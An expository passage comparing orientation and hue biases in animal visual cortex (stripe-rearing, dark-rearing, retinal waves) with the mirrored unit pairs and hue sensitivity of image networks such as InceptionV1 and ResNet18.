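Animal experiments have come closer to removing orientations from visual experience. In 1970, two groups raised kittens in surroundings with only horizontal or only vertical lines. The kittens later behaved as if blind to lines in the direction they had not seen, and an unusually large share of their orientation-selective neurons preferred the familiar one. According to *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes*, the bias persisted after years of normal vision.

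Later imaging found a less extreme effect. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which the familiar orientation occupied up to twice as much of the visual cortex as the one at right angles to it, so the unfamiliar orientation had lost area but was still represented. Henderson and Serences also cite studies in which animals that had seen only diagonal lines still had some neurons tuned to horizontal and vertical.

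Animals raised in darkness provide evidence against a purely visual origin. They still develop rough orientation maps, although the tuning is weak, and their cardinal bias is even stronger than that of animals with normal vision. In young ferrets, the bias decreases after the eyes open. Zhao and colleagues conclude that experience refines an existing bias.

Orientation maps begin to form before an animal can see. Waves of spontaneous activity spread across the retina and produce patterns in the cortex that partly predict the adult map. In one experiment, researchers rerouted connections from the retina into the auditory pathway, and similar maps developed in the auditory cortex. Neurons covering different orientations can therefore arise from structured activity without natural images. Retinal waves are still input with their own statistics, so these findings are not evidence that the maps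 can form without data.

The results in darkness also don't rule out an indirect role for natural scenes. Henderson and Serences note that evolution could have adapted the visual system to horizontal and vertical contours, and that this adaptation could now be genetically encoded. Other causes may be anatomical, such as the special role of the horizontal axis in balance and eye movements.

Researchers have sometimes disputed even whether adult animals have a cardinal bias. Recordings from single neurons in macaques gave conflicting results. Fang, Cai and Lu (2022), in *Orientation anisotropies in macaque visual areas*, analysed a large set of optical images and found an uneven distribution of orientation preferences in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and in the later area V4.

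Experience can also change which orientations an adult animal uses. *Mice use robust and common strategies to discriminate natural scenes* describes mice that learned to tell photographs apart and relied more on some orientations than others. When four other mice learned the same photographs turned by 90°, the bias also turned by about 90°. Like the experiments with VGG-16, this shows that the images set the preference. The mice already had neurons for every orientation before training.

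The comparison with InceptionV1 is limited because the network has no equivalent of retinal waves. Its filters start as random numbers, so any regularity in them must come from training, the architecture or both. Dark-rearing shows that a visual system can develop oriented detectors without visual experience, but it isn't evidence that a convolutional network does. The stripe-rearing results are more relevant and suggest that removing an orientation from the training images would weaken the detectors for that orientation.

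### Why mirrored pairs outlast rotated copies

A left-right flip changes a typical photograph much less than a rotation does. After a flip, the sky is still above the ground, light still comes from above, and animals are still on their feet. Horizontal and vertical contours keep their directions, and the two diagonal directions swap. A dog facing left in one photograph could as easily face right in another.

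The statistics of photographs are only approximately symmetric under a left-right flip. Flipping a photograph reverses any writing, makes the numbers on a clock run counterclockwise, and moves a car's steering wheel to the other side. A network could use such details to distinguish original pictures from mirrored ones, but most ImageNet categories don't depend on them.

The near-symmetry explains why left-right pairs become common in the middle layers while rotated copies become rare. Dogs' heads in profile commonly face either way, so a detector for each direction is useful, but a detector for an upside-down head would seldom fire. The same explanation fits the pair of units for a human beside an animal, since photographers have no strong reason to put the human on a particular side.

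Many training recipes also flip half the images at random, which makes the training set exactly symmetric and, as Benjamin and colleagues note, makes the distribution of orientations symmetric about the vertical axis. It is uncertain whether flips contributed to the pairs in InceptionV1. Szegedy and colleagues don't list them among their changes to the training images, although they used mirrored crops when testing the network.

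The mirrored pairs probably don't depend on deliberately flipping images during training. In Bökman and Kahl's averaging test, a network trained on CIFAR-10 without flipped images was nearly as mirror-symmetric as one trained with them. However, CIFAR-10 images are small, and the test measures the symmetry of the whole network rather than the pairs in its middle layers.

A network can also respond to mirrored views with one unit instead of two. Farzmahdi and others (2024), cited by Jeon and colleagues, found that convolutional networks trained to recognise objects from any viewpoint developed mirror-symmetric tuning, in which a unit responds similarly to two views that are mirror images of each other. Some neurons in the primate visual cortex also respond this way. InceptionV1 has both arrangements, since its mirrored dog-head units feed later units that respond to heads facing either direction.

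The labels may explain the order of these steps. A dog has the same label whichever way it faces, so the final layers don't need to preserve the direction. Earlier layers do, because the direction determines which side of the head the snout is on.

### Uneven hues

Hue allows a cleaner test than orientation, because a square pixel grid does not favour any hue. Benjamin and colleagues counted the hues of all strongly coloured pixels in the ImageNet training photographs. They then showed ResNet18 plain-coloured images and measured how much each layer's activations changed when the hue shifted slightly. The layers were more sensitive to hues that were common in the photographs.

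To test whether the photographs determined how the network's sensitivity was distributed across hues, researchers shifted every hue in ImageNet by 90° around the colour wheel and retrained the network. Its sensitivity shifted correspondingly. As with the rotated photographs, every hue in the original set was still present after the shift, so the result is evidence about the distribution of sensitivity, not about why a hue family exists.

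The hue counts help to separate the data hypothesis from the symmetry argument. Some hues are much more common than others in photographs, so shifting all hues around the colour wheel is not a symmetry of photographs, and the symmetry argument gives no reason to expect units for many different hues. Yet InceptionV1 has colour contrast and colour centre-surround units for a range of hues. The data hypothesis can account for these units, because even an uncommon hue may appear often enough to be worth detecting.
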